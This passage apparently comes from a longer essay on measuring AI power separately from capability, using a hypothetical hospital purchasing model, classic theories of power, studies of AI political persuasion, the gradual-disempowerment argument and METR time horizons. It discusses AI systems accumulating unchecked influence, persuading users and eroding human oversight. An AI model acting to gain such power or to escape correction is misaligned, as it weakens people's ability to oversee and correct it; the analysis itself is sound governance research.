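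The table also doesn't show that the clerk in deployment A has stopped reading the drafts, because the model still needs her approval and every score stays the same. Relative counting better captures the effect of the buyers leaving before deployment C. While they worked there, the model's knowledge of suppliers and prices was one copy among several. After they leave, the group no longer has its own copies, so the same data gives the model more power.

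Computing is an awkward item on the list because it affects both a system's capability and its power. A hospital group that pays for more computing can let the model work longer on each order, which improves its results as extra time did on the test, or run more copies of the model to handle more orders. Seeing how power changes while capability stays fixed therefore requires holding the computing per task constant.

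The other resources that the hospitals hand over are easier to separate from capability, because the hospitals can raise or lower a spending cap, cancel a password or close off a set of records without changing the model's test score. On a resource-based theory, capability and power can be separated except where skill is itself the resource. The hospitals can't withhold the model's skill at explaining an offer while they use it to write explanations. If a new version explains its choices more convincingly, the clerk may approve more of them, and the model will have gained power even though its money score is 0.

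## Power as a relation between agents

Relational theories hold that power exists between agents, and that its size is the difference one agent makes to another's behaviour. If a new version of the model persuades the clerk in deployment A to approve more of its drafts, the hospitals can measure its gain in power by comparing what she orders with and without its advice.

### Dahl's measure of power

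Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) starts from the intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway. A policeman at a junction where most cars go straight does have power over the drivers if he signals them to turn and they turn.

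A full description of someone's power has four parts on this account. The base is everything the person can draw on, such as a US president's right to veto bills and hand out jobs. The means are what the person does with the base, such as promising a judgeship. The scope is the set of responses the person can obtain, such as the Senate passing a bill. The amount is how much the person's action changes the probability of a response. Dahl called it M, from the German *Macht*:

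$$M = P(B \text{ does } x \mid A \text{ does } w) - P(B \text{ does } x \mid A \text{ does not do } w)$$

Here w is A's action and x is B's response. Dahl imagined a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays. If Dahl asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1%, M is 0, and Dahl has no power over Jones's holiday reading, at least by asking. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The base of this power is a professor's right to fail students, and the means is the threat.

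M can also be negative. Dahl's example is a father whose son always goes swimming when asked to stay home and mow the lawn. The political scientist William Riker pointed out in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) that a father who expects this reaction can exploit it by ordering the opposite of what he wants.

Suppose the model in deployment A drafts an order for a particular surgical dressing. The clerk approves the draft with probability 0.9. If the model had not drafted it, she would have ordered the same dressing with probability 0.3. M is therefore 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The model has no permission to buy anything, and the auditor gave it a money score of 0, but it has considerable power over what the hospital buys.

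The result depends on the clerk as much as on the draft. Here are some invented figures for five clerks who receive the same draft from the same model:

| Clerk | Probability of approving the draft | Probability of ordering the dressing without it | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims the drafts | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Has stopped reading them | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Has read a warning about the model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
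| Already prefers this dressing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Resents the model | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The first and fourth clerks approve the draft equally often, so the hospital could not tell from a log of approvals that the model has power over only one of them. Dahl met this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. Nobody had kept systematic records of what senators did before each vote, so the researchers had to infer influence from the vote itself. A senator who only guessed how the majority would vote, and then voted with it, would have ranked at the top. Dahl called such a senator a chameleon. A purchasing model that has learned to predict the clerk's choices could also be a chameleon, with a 95% approval rate and no influence on her. The hospital could test for this by withholding drafts for a random selection of orders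 and seeing what she buys.

Dahl's measure of power, M, does not depend on what A intends. This makes it convenient for AI systems, because one can measure a program's effect on a clerk without deciding whether the program has intentions. Applying M to software extends Dahl's definition, since he limited actors to people and human groups.

### Comparing one agent's power with another's

Dahl thought that a list of bases and means only helps us guess what responses each person could get, so it does not by itself compare their power. If we could observe the responses directly, we would hardly need the list. The auditor's table of money, credentials and data for deployments A, B and C is such a list.

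Dahl also doubted that the responses fit on a single scale. He could get each of ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon with a probability close to 1. The New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. The two cases differ in scope, in the number of people and in the change in probability, and he saw no valid way to combine the three. For the same reason, it is hard to rank an M of 0.6 over one clerk's choice of dressings against an M of 0.1 over which gloves 300 nurses ask for, and the ranking depends on why the hospitals want to know.

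M also leaves out power that doesn't work by changing anyone's behaviour. Riker imagined three people who have equal chances of deciding an outcome and no chance of influencing one another. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each of them a third of the power, but M between any two of them is 0. When the hospitals move to deployment C, the model no longer has any power over a purchasing clerk, because no clerk is left to approve its orders, but it has far more power over what the hospitals buy. M measures power over people, so an auditor who used it alone would miss much of a system's power to bring things about.

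### The costs of refusing

Two hospitals could have the same M even if a clerk in the first can reject the model's draft with a click, while a clerk in the second must write a justification and delay an operation. John Harsanyi's *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* (1962) argued that a measure of power needs to include such costs. He called B's cost of not complying the strength of A's power, so the model's power is stronger in the second hospital. He also counted what it costs A to acquire and use power. A salesman who wants to win over a thousand clerks has to spend time on each one, while a model can write to all of them for little more than the price of the computing.

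The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, started from B's side and treated A's power over B as equal to B's dependence on A:

$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$

B depends on A more when B cares more about the goals A can help with, and less when B can easily reach them some other way. A home builder depends heavily on a lender if she badly wants the house and no other bank will lend to her. Emerson concluded that power belongs to the relation, so saying "X has power" means nothing until we specify over whom. The clerk in deployment A depends on the model to compare suppliers. If she keeps her own price list up to date, the model loses some of its power over her without any change to its software or permissions.

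Her price list is an example of one of the four ways Emerson thought an unequal relation could become more balanced. The weaker party can find alternatives or care less about what the stronger one provides. The stronger party can come to care more about what the weaker one provides, or lose its own alternatives, for example when the weaker parties form a coalition. The last two would have little effect on a purchasing model, which doesn't obviously want anything from the clerk. They would work better on its developer, who wants the hospitals' money and would have to take notice if all 40 threatened to leave together.

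Two agents can depend on each other. In deployment A, the model can't complete an order unless the clerk approves it, and she can't easily compare suppliers without the model. On Emerson's account, each has power over the other, even if their dependence is equal.

### Agendas and desires

Dahl's best-known study of power, *Who Governs?* (1961), examined decisions in the city of New Haven and looked for the people who got policies adopted or blocked. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people also exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up. New Haven had a citizens' commission that never initiated or vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz thought the commission might equally have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would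 oppose.

The model in deployment A has this kind of control over the agenda when it shows the clerk three dressings out of the 40 on the market. She may choose freely among the three, and an auditor who studied only those choices would see no sign of the model's influence. To detect it, the auditor would have to ask what she would have ordered from the full list.

It is debatable whether this objection applies to Dahl's definition or only to his research in New Haven. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, argues that Bachrach and Baratz criticised just one of the book's six practical measures of influence and never mentioned the 1957 definition, which is broad enough to include control of the agenda. M can cover the case of the dressings if w stands for leaving one off the list. However, Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, pointed out that Dahl required a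 positive action by the power holder and a demonstrable connection with the person influenced. He argued that these conditions exclude manipulation of information and cases like the mayor's, where one side adapts in advance to what it expects of the other. Baldwin notes that Dahl accepted part of this criticism in 1976, after a book by Nagel, and revised the definition so that A's preferences lead to the change in B's behaviour. The revised definition works for a citizens' commission, but it is less convenient than M for an AI system because somebody has to establish what the model prefers.

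The sociologist Steven Lukes added a further form of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He asked whether it is not "the supreme exercise of power" to give others the desires one wants them to have (quoted in Social Theory Applied, *social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension*, 2013). A clerk who has used the purchasing model for two years may have come to want the dressings it favours. She would then order them with or without a draft, and M would fall to 0, as it does for the fourth clerk in the table, indicating no power just when the model's influence on her had become complete. A fairer comparison would use what she ordered before the model arrived, or what similar clerks who have never used it order.

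Even then, a change in her desires doesn't show that the model has harmed her. She may simply have learned which dressings are better. Lukes at first defined power as always working against the interests of the person subject to it. According to Baldwin, Lukes dropped this condition in 2005 and gave seat belts, teaching and parenting as examples of power that can benefit people. Baldwin still objects to how Lukes treats one of his main cases, the steelworkers of Gary, Indiana, who put up with badly polluted air. Lukes assumes that the workers would not have lost jobs if the air had been cleaner, and without that assumption their silence could have been a reasonable choice. Anyone who claims that an AI system has distorted people's desires faces the same difficulty, because they must explain what those people would have wanted otherwise and why that would have been better for them.

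### Power that nobody has used

According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, one agent dominates another when it could interfere in the other's choices and nobody else controls whether it does. The usual example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still unfree because the master could start interfering at any time. For Pettit, the master's good will doesn't remove the domination, because only an external check can do that.

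The small supplier in deployment C sells mainly to the 40 hospitals. Even if the model has renewed the supplier's contract on fair terms every year, it could drop the supplier tomorrow, and none of the remaining staff could step in. On Pettit's view, the supplier is therefore dominated even though nothing bad has happened to it. Training the model to treat suppliers fairly would not end the domination, because that resembles improving the master's character. The hospitals would have to hire a buyer with the authority to reverse the model's decisions, or give the supplier a right of appeal.

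Pettit's critics object that he sets a very high standard for freedom, since many people could interfere with one another but don't. A model's trained habits are also arguably steadier than a master's moods, but the developer can replace the model whenever it likes, and the supplier has no say in that. A developer's evidence that a model behaves well helps predict what it will do to the supplier, but gives the supplier no control over the model.

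### Whether the power belongs to the system

So far, we have treated the model as the agent whose power we are measuring. A hospital manager might say that the model is only a tool and that the power belongs to the hospitals. Lazar gives three rough conditions under which A very likely has power over B: A can substantially affect B, A can do otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls A. He counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems with power over their users. These conditions are much weaker than those for being a moral agent or being conscious.

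The purchasing model in deployment A meets the first condition, because it changes what the clerk buys. It meets the second if we count its ability to draft a different order. Knight's trading program and the Robodebt calculation do not meet the second, because neither could do otherwise. The third is harder to judge, because control can mean several things. Managers can switch the model off, so they control whether it has any power over the clerk. They do not check which three dressings it shows her 300 times a day, so they have little control over how it uses that power. If they told it to favour one supplier, they would hold the power to steer her towards that supplier.

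Dahl suggested looking at who acts first. He described a company president whose senior staff obey every new policy at once. An investigator then discovers that the head of sales had proposed each of those policies to the president beforehand. Hospital managers could be in the president's position if they announced purchasing policies that the model had proposed and they had not really examined. The managers would still have the authority and the staff would obey them, but the model would have much of the power over purchasing.

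Lazar also distinguishes three dimensions of power. Degree is how large and robust the effects on a person are. A system that decides whether someone lives or dies has a higher degree of power than one that picks the advertisements they see. Scope is how much of the person's life the power affects. Concentration depends on how many people the same agent has power over. The model's power over the clerk is narrow in scope because it covers only what she orders at work. But one model advises the clerks in all 40 hospitals, so its power is more concentrated than that of 40 separate human advisers.

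Many small effects can add up to a great deal of power. Lazar gives the example of an agent that can shift each person in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent. Suppose 10 million voters are split equally between two parties, and a system makes each voter on one side 0.5 percentage points more likely to switch. M over each of those voters is only 0.005, but about 25,000 of them change sides and the other party wins by about 50,000 votes.

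### Experiments on people who talk to AI systems

A randomised experiment can estimate M directly by comparing people whom an AI system tried to persuade with similar people whom it did not. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two such studies. Participants talked with an AI system that tried to get them to support a real petition, on topics such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. A control group talked with an AI system about a neutral, non-political topic. The first study combined five AI models with three types of conversation, and the second tried eight persuasion strategies. The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by more than 10 percentage points, so M was a little over 0.1.

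That is far below Dahl's 0.98 over Jones, but Dahl was threatening a student he knew, while the AI systems were only talking to strangers. The effects were broadly consistent across the models. Unexpectedly, the conversations that most increased support for a petition were not reliably the ones that got the most signatures, so a developer who measured only changes in opinion could misjudge its system's power over what people do.

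An AI system's power over people also depends on what they expect from it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports studies in which a randomly chosen group received a general warning before all participants talked with a language model that tried to change their views. Participants reported their beliefs at the start and again after the conversation. The warning helped protect people from persuasion without changing the model, so the model had less power over them even though its capability was the same.

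*Just the Facts* (2026) uses a similar method to find out which parts of a dialogue with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate, while keeping the content of the AI's arguments constant. Others received a single tailored message instead of a dialogue. If removing one part weakens the effect, that part was contributing to it.

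Track records are harder to study, because a system that has been helpful may also have been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares an AI persuader's first attempt, before it had a track record, with its last, after it had built a record of being helpful. When the participant and the persuader disagreed, the persuader was right 63% of the time at the first attempt and 49% at the last, so the researchers had to control for whether it was right to isolate the effect of its reputation. If the clerk began to approve more drafts, the hospitals would need a similar correction, because the drafts might have improved.

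An AI system may not need to argue to influence people. The second study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) randomly assigned 601 people to receive a prediction of what they would choose from either an AI or a random wheel. Some first answered a chatbot's questions about how they make decisions. As the title indicates, people who have faith in an AI's predictions may consider fewer possible futures. This influence comes from what people believe about the system, so someone who thinks its predictions are no better than the wheel's has less reason to defer to it.

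*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) described the general pattern decades earlier, using the example of an armed sentry who orders three men in turn to halt. The first is a soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries, and would have stopped for an unarmed one. The second is a saboteur who rushes the gate, and the sentry shoots him without getting him to obey. The third wants to die and ignores the order so that the sentry will kill him, which gives him power over the sentry. The gun and the order are the same each time. Bachrach and Baratz reserved the word "power" for compliance out of fear of a penalty, so they would call the model's effect on the clerk influence. Their example applies to influence as well.

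Relational power therefore can't be measured by examining the model alone, because it changes when the people interacting with the model change. A developer can measure how persuasive its model is with volunteers, as long as it reports who they were and what they knew about the system. The hospitals would have to measure M again with their own clerks, and again after training them, reducing their number, or giving them another 100 drafts a day to check.

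## Power as a position others depend on

In deployment C, there is no longer a clerk for the model to influence, but 40 hospitals would run short of supplies if the model stopped. Structural theories attribute this kind of power to a position in arrangements that others depend on and cannot easily leave. Emerson linked power to dependence between two parties. Structural theories extend the idea to rules, networks and roles that many parties share, including some who never deal with the powerful party.

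### Setting the terms on which others deal

The British political economist Susan Strange distinguished relational power, which gets someone to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from structural power, which shapes the frameworks within which states, firms and people deal with one another. She distrusted static indicators of national power, and saw America's lead in technology and services and the dollar's place as the main international currency as better signs of its lasting power. If a Korean firm pays a Chilean mine in dollars, both need banks with access to the American financial system, even though the US government has made no demand of either.

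Almost any advantage can look structural after the fact, so a claim of structural power needs specific evidence. A researcher could find out who wrote the rules, who had to adapt when they changed, and how hard it is to work outside them. Suppose the model in deployment C reads only catalogues in one data format. Suppliers would convert their catalogues, then ask their own manufacturers for data in that format. The model would have changed how those manufacturers do business, even though they have never sold anything to a hospital. If suppliers could ignore the format without losing sales, the model would have no structural power over them.

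Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, count as power any effect of social relations on how far actors can control their own circumstances. They classify it along two dimensions. Power can work through what existing actors do to one another, or through the relations that make them the kind of actor they are. It can also work directly between particular parties, or diffusely, through institutions and shared ideas. Applied to the hospitals, their four types look like this:

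| Type | How it works | Example | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | One actor directly controls another | The model tells a glove maker to cut its price or lose its contract | The glove maker cuts a price it would otherwise have kept |
| Institutional | Actors control others indirectly, through rules and organisations | A minimum order size shuts out small suppliers | Small suppliers lose sales when the rule arrives and regain them when it goes |
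| Structural | A direct relation gives each side its role and its options | A supplier exists only to serve this one buyer | New owners of the supplier face the same limits as the old ones |
| Productive | Shared ideas and categories shape who people are and what they want | Hospitals begin to call nurses who reject the model's choices "noncompliant" | Nurses and managers behave differently once the label exists |

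"Structural" has a narrower meaning in this scheme than in the rest of this section, where it would also cover the minimum order size. Barnett and Duvall don't count free persuasion as power, so by their definition the model in deployment A would exercise none if it honestly convinced the clerk that a dressing was better. They present the four types of power as complementary, and one purchasing system could easily involve all four.

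### Control of a hub

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that large networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. If its own laws and institutions allow, a state with legal authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect.

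Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used SWIFT data to find organisations funding terrorists. In 2012, the United States and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, as a book review in Lawfare recounts.

These events alone might only show that the United States is rich and well armed, so Farrell and Newman compare financial messaging with the internet. In finance, they expect the United States and its allies to be able to collect information and cut other states off, as long as they agree. On the internet, they expect the United States to be able to collect information without its allies, but not to cut other states off, because it lacks the domestic institutions to demand this. American wealth and military strength are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the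 difference. Two historical cases are still a small test, and Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected networks to have several hubs and become less lopsided over time. SWIFT would not have been much of a chokepoint if the Iranian banks could have moved to another network cheaply within weeks.

### Whether structures have power or only agents do

In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver says he has orders from the bank, which has orders from the East, and the farmer can't work out whom to shoot. The political theorist Clarissa Hayward thinks such cases show that power need not belong to anyone. On her view, it lies in the laws, norms and other boundaries that limit what everybody can do, including those who seem to be in charge. The philosopher Sally Haslanger similarly argues that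 laws and practices can oppress a group even if no individual oppresses it.

Lazar and Dowding attribute power only to agents. One reason is that a mountain range also limits what people can do, and we don't usually say it has power over them. Hayward could answer that people made the laws and could change them together, though not individually. But then the power to change the laws seems to belong to those people.

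Guzzini (1993) proposed a compromise for international relations that reserves "power" for agents and uses "governance" for effects that no particular agent causes. Barnett and Duvall object that governance always involves power, and that Guzzini's definition leaves out the unintended effects of social relations on what people can do.

Dowding calls a group systematically lucky if its position regularly gets it what it wants without any effort. Business owners are the standard example. A government that wants to be re-elected needs jobs and growth, so it often adopts policies that suit business even when nobody has lobbied for them. Suppose one dressing manufacturer's catalogue happens to be the easiest for the hospitals' model to read, so the model orders from that manufacturer more often. The manufacturer is lucky in every hospital, but it may have no power over any of them. To find out,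 we would have to see whether it could keep its orders after the hospitals changed models or began to resist. Its luck can turn into power if it uses the extra income to buy its competitors.

Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "power", and both sides could agree on every fact about the hospitals. If power is what a system can bring about, a position gives power to whoever occupies it, and the structure itself has none. But an auditor who looks only for powerful agents may overlook people who have lost power without anyone trying to take it.

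### Positions that AI systems can occupy

Suppose a neighbouring hospital group gives the same model the same budget and permissions as in deployment C, but keeps six buyers who do the purchasing themselves for one week each month. Both groups stock enough dressings and insulin for 14 days. If the neighbour switched the model off, its buyers could take over within three days. In deployment C, managers would need about four months to hire buyers and learn which suppliers are reliable, so the hospitals would be short of supplies for about three and a half months. The model scores 95% and has the same budget and permissions in both groups, but only the neighbour could switch it off without running short of supplies.

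*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) gives three signs that a technology has become infrastructure: others organise their work around it, they need access to it to take part, and they can't replace it without serious disruption. Deployment C shows the third sign. It would show the other two once suppliers had converted their catalogues and could sell to the hospitals only through the model.

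It is less clear who holds the power that comes with this position. Herrera, drawing on Strange, attributes this power to those who control the finance, computing, standards and cloud platforms behind AI. For example, the model's developer could double its fee and the hospitals in deployment C would have to pay. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, instead treat some AI systems as actors in society alongside people, states and enterprises. They do so because of the systems' position and effects, without claiming that the systems are conscious or count as persons. Both descriptions can fit deployment C, where the developer has power over the fee and the model chooses between suppliers thousands of times a year without anyone checking. Neither paper tests its framework on data about how hard particular systems are to replace.

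A position can also arise from many deployments that are harmless individually. Suppose 200 hospital groups, which together buy most of a country's gloves, each run a copy of the model under deployment B's ceilings, and two glove makers offer equally good terms. If each group had its own buyer choosing at random, each maker would almost always win between 40% and 60% of the groups. Copies of one model that see the same offers may all pick the same maker, and the other could go out of business. This could happen even though each group only gave its copy permission to buy gloves and the copies never communicated. In practice the copies would see different prices and have different instructions, so they would agree less often, but possibly still far more often than 200 separate buyers would.

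The developer could also shift all 200 groups' orders with one update, which makes it a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense. It could withdraw the service from a group, and if its contracts let it read the orders, it would know what nearly every hospital in the country was buying. A single fault could stop purchasing at all the groups at once. A group that had planned to hire temporary buyers in an emergency would then compete with 199 others for them, so how easily it could replace its copy depends partly on what the other groups have done.

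Structural power therefore depends least on the capability of any one system. Skill is itself a resource, and a more persuasive model has more influence over the same clerk, but the neighbour's six buyers weaken the model's position without changing its skills or permissions. Structural power is also the hardest kind to see by inspecting one deployment. An auditor who visited one of the 200 groups would find a model allowed to spend 50,000 euros a day, which seems modest. She would have to know about the other 199 to realise that the copies together could determine which glove maker survives.

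### Losing influence without a power-seeking system

People also occupy positions that others depend on. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could end this dependence, and that humanity could then permanently lose its influence even if no AI system sought power. Their argument has six premises:

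1. Economies, governments and other large social systems now give people what they want fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
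5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually struggle even to survive.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Kulveit and colleagues note that for over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour. If AI did most of that work, wages would no longer give people much say in what the economy produces. For governments, their closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Such states can be less responsive to their people because they don't need to tax them and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't settle much about established democracies. Norway is democratic despite its oil wealth, but it also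 taxes its citizens heavily.

Competition drives the process. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would come to depend on the government while it stopped depending on their taxes. People could remain wealthy and still vote while having less and less effect on what happens.

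Critics have asked who would lose power. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes on the Alignment Forum, points out that people would still own capital after their wages disappeared. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax them. The likely result would be extreme concentration of power among some people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. In that case one group of people replaced another, so it doesn't show that all owners could lose out to machines. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Gradual disempowerment*, a co-author of the paper told a critic that serious disempowerment was possible even if the critic's more hopeful assumptions mostly held, and expected the assumption about AI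 rights to weaken first. The critic still wanted a concrete account of how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. This objection is strong against the claim that everyone would lose influence, but much weaker for people who own no capital, and the notes describe the case for disempowerment as much more convincing for them.

The notes also argue that the threat largely disappears if AI systems reliably do what their users want. People could ask a truthful assistant whether they were losing control and, if so, coordinate to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that society can drift even if each system follows its instructions. Each hospital's model could buy exactly what its managers asked for while glove makers went out of business. Another commenter observed that people's wishes can also conflict. Someone who prefers not to cause trouble may get what they want from an assistant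 every day and still be unhappy with the outcome.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks the argument leaves out conflict. It includes feedback that makes the loss of influence worse, but hardly any that would slow it down, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in Europe, China and the United States, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely. However, strikes work because employers need the strikers, so resistance would be most effective early, while companies still need workers and governments still need people to staff their police and armies.

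Some 2026 replies concern what political power people would keep. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, notes that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that voting may continue but doubt that it will have much effect once a government can function without its citizens' cooperation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter condition for permanent disempowerment: people must lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence alone doesn't prove disempowerment, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules, as the neighbouring hospital group does by keeping its buyers in practice.

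Other work develops the mechanism without confirming it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that come to see human deliberation as slow and costly, and remove it. This process requires neither malice nor a sudden jump in AI capability. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a single AI system with the goal of improving human welfare could also leave people with authority in name only, without any competition between systems. If so, we could not tell from people's loss of real authority alone which process had caused it.

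The largest body of data comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The study looked for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, or lead users to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions. Distorted beliefs were the most common kind, with severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In conversations that users had submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user who sends feedback may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues distinguish what they measured from the more permanent, structural loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. For example, a citizen could have accurate beliefs and act on her own values, but still have no influence over a government that didn't need her.

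A direct test would have to show that institutions become less responsive to people as the institutions depend on them less. Researchers don't yet agree on what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much those systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws become. Laws can become more complex for many reasons, and labour's share can fall while voters keep their influence. Unsupervised spending is a closer measure of the power of the 200 purchasing models, but someone would have to add it up across all the hospital groups, because each group has records only of its own spending.

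## How capability and power can be measured apart

A capability test gives every model the same tools and conditions, so differences in scores come from the models. A measure of power, by contrast, has to record how the tools, the people involved and their dependence on the system differ between deployments. Capability tests are much further developed, partly because researchers can run them on their own computers.

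### Task length as a measure of capability

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task on which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

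$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 40 hours would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

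Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours at the end of 2025. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The tests had too few long tasks to distinguish the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. The working-week figure that Faisal reported for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from that update, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

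METR keeps many conditions fixed to get these numbers. People and models generally receive the same instructions and tools, the tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. METR also picks suitable software for running each model, fixes spurious failures, and checks for cheating. When it changed its tasks and software in January 2026, the new estimates for 14 models mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). The tests also hold permissions fixed, since every tool a task needs is available and nobody has to approve anything. The hospitals' model would therefore have the same horizon in deployments A, B and C. A long horizon suggests that a model could carry out a long project if someone gave it one, but it doesn't show whether anyone has done so.

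Results change a great deal under less tidy conditions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, it puts the benchmark horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a different capability index, and he discusses the objections that this index may be unsuitable and that some of the in-house tasks may have been impossible. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI also found a gap when it gave six models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its capability index.

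These comparisons show how well models work in a real office, which is a harder test of capability but not a measure of power. A model that can reliably do only 12 minutes of work may still have access to every server in the company.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which comes much closer to power. They wanted to know "how much control or influence" an agent has, a phrase that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes before setting out their definition. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it later observes. For a single action it is

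$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S) = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S) - H(S \mid A) \big]$$

A is the action and S is the later state, as far as the agent can sense it. H(S) is our uncertainty about the state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. Engineers use the same formula to calculate how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that the maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions, while the environment's response to each action stays fixed.

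Imagine a delivery robot that must leave a hospital storeroom through one of four doors, each leading to a different corridor. If it picks each door equally often, we start with 2 bits of uncertainty about where it will end up, since log₂ 4 = 2. Its choice removes that uncertainty, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If the staff lock two of the doors, only two outcomes remain and its empowerment falls to 1 bit, even though its motors and software haven't changed.

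| Storeroom | Uncertainty about the corridor | Uncertainty once we know the choice | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four working doors | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Two doors locked | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Four doors, but a random door opens instead half the time | 2 bits | 1.55 bits | 0.45 bits |
| Four doors to the same corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Empowerment depends on whether the robot's choices make a difference, so having more doors does not necessarily increase it. In the third row, the robot still reaches all four corridors, but mostly by chance.

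Like ableness, empowerment covers what an agent could do as well as what it does. *Empowerment* (2013) points out that the way of acting that reaches the maximum differs from how the agent actually behaves. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the connection between an agent's body and its environment, not a score for the program controlling it, which may use only part of what is available. On that reading, an auditor could measure the robot's empowerment by inspecting the doors and motors, without testing its software.

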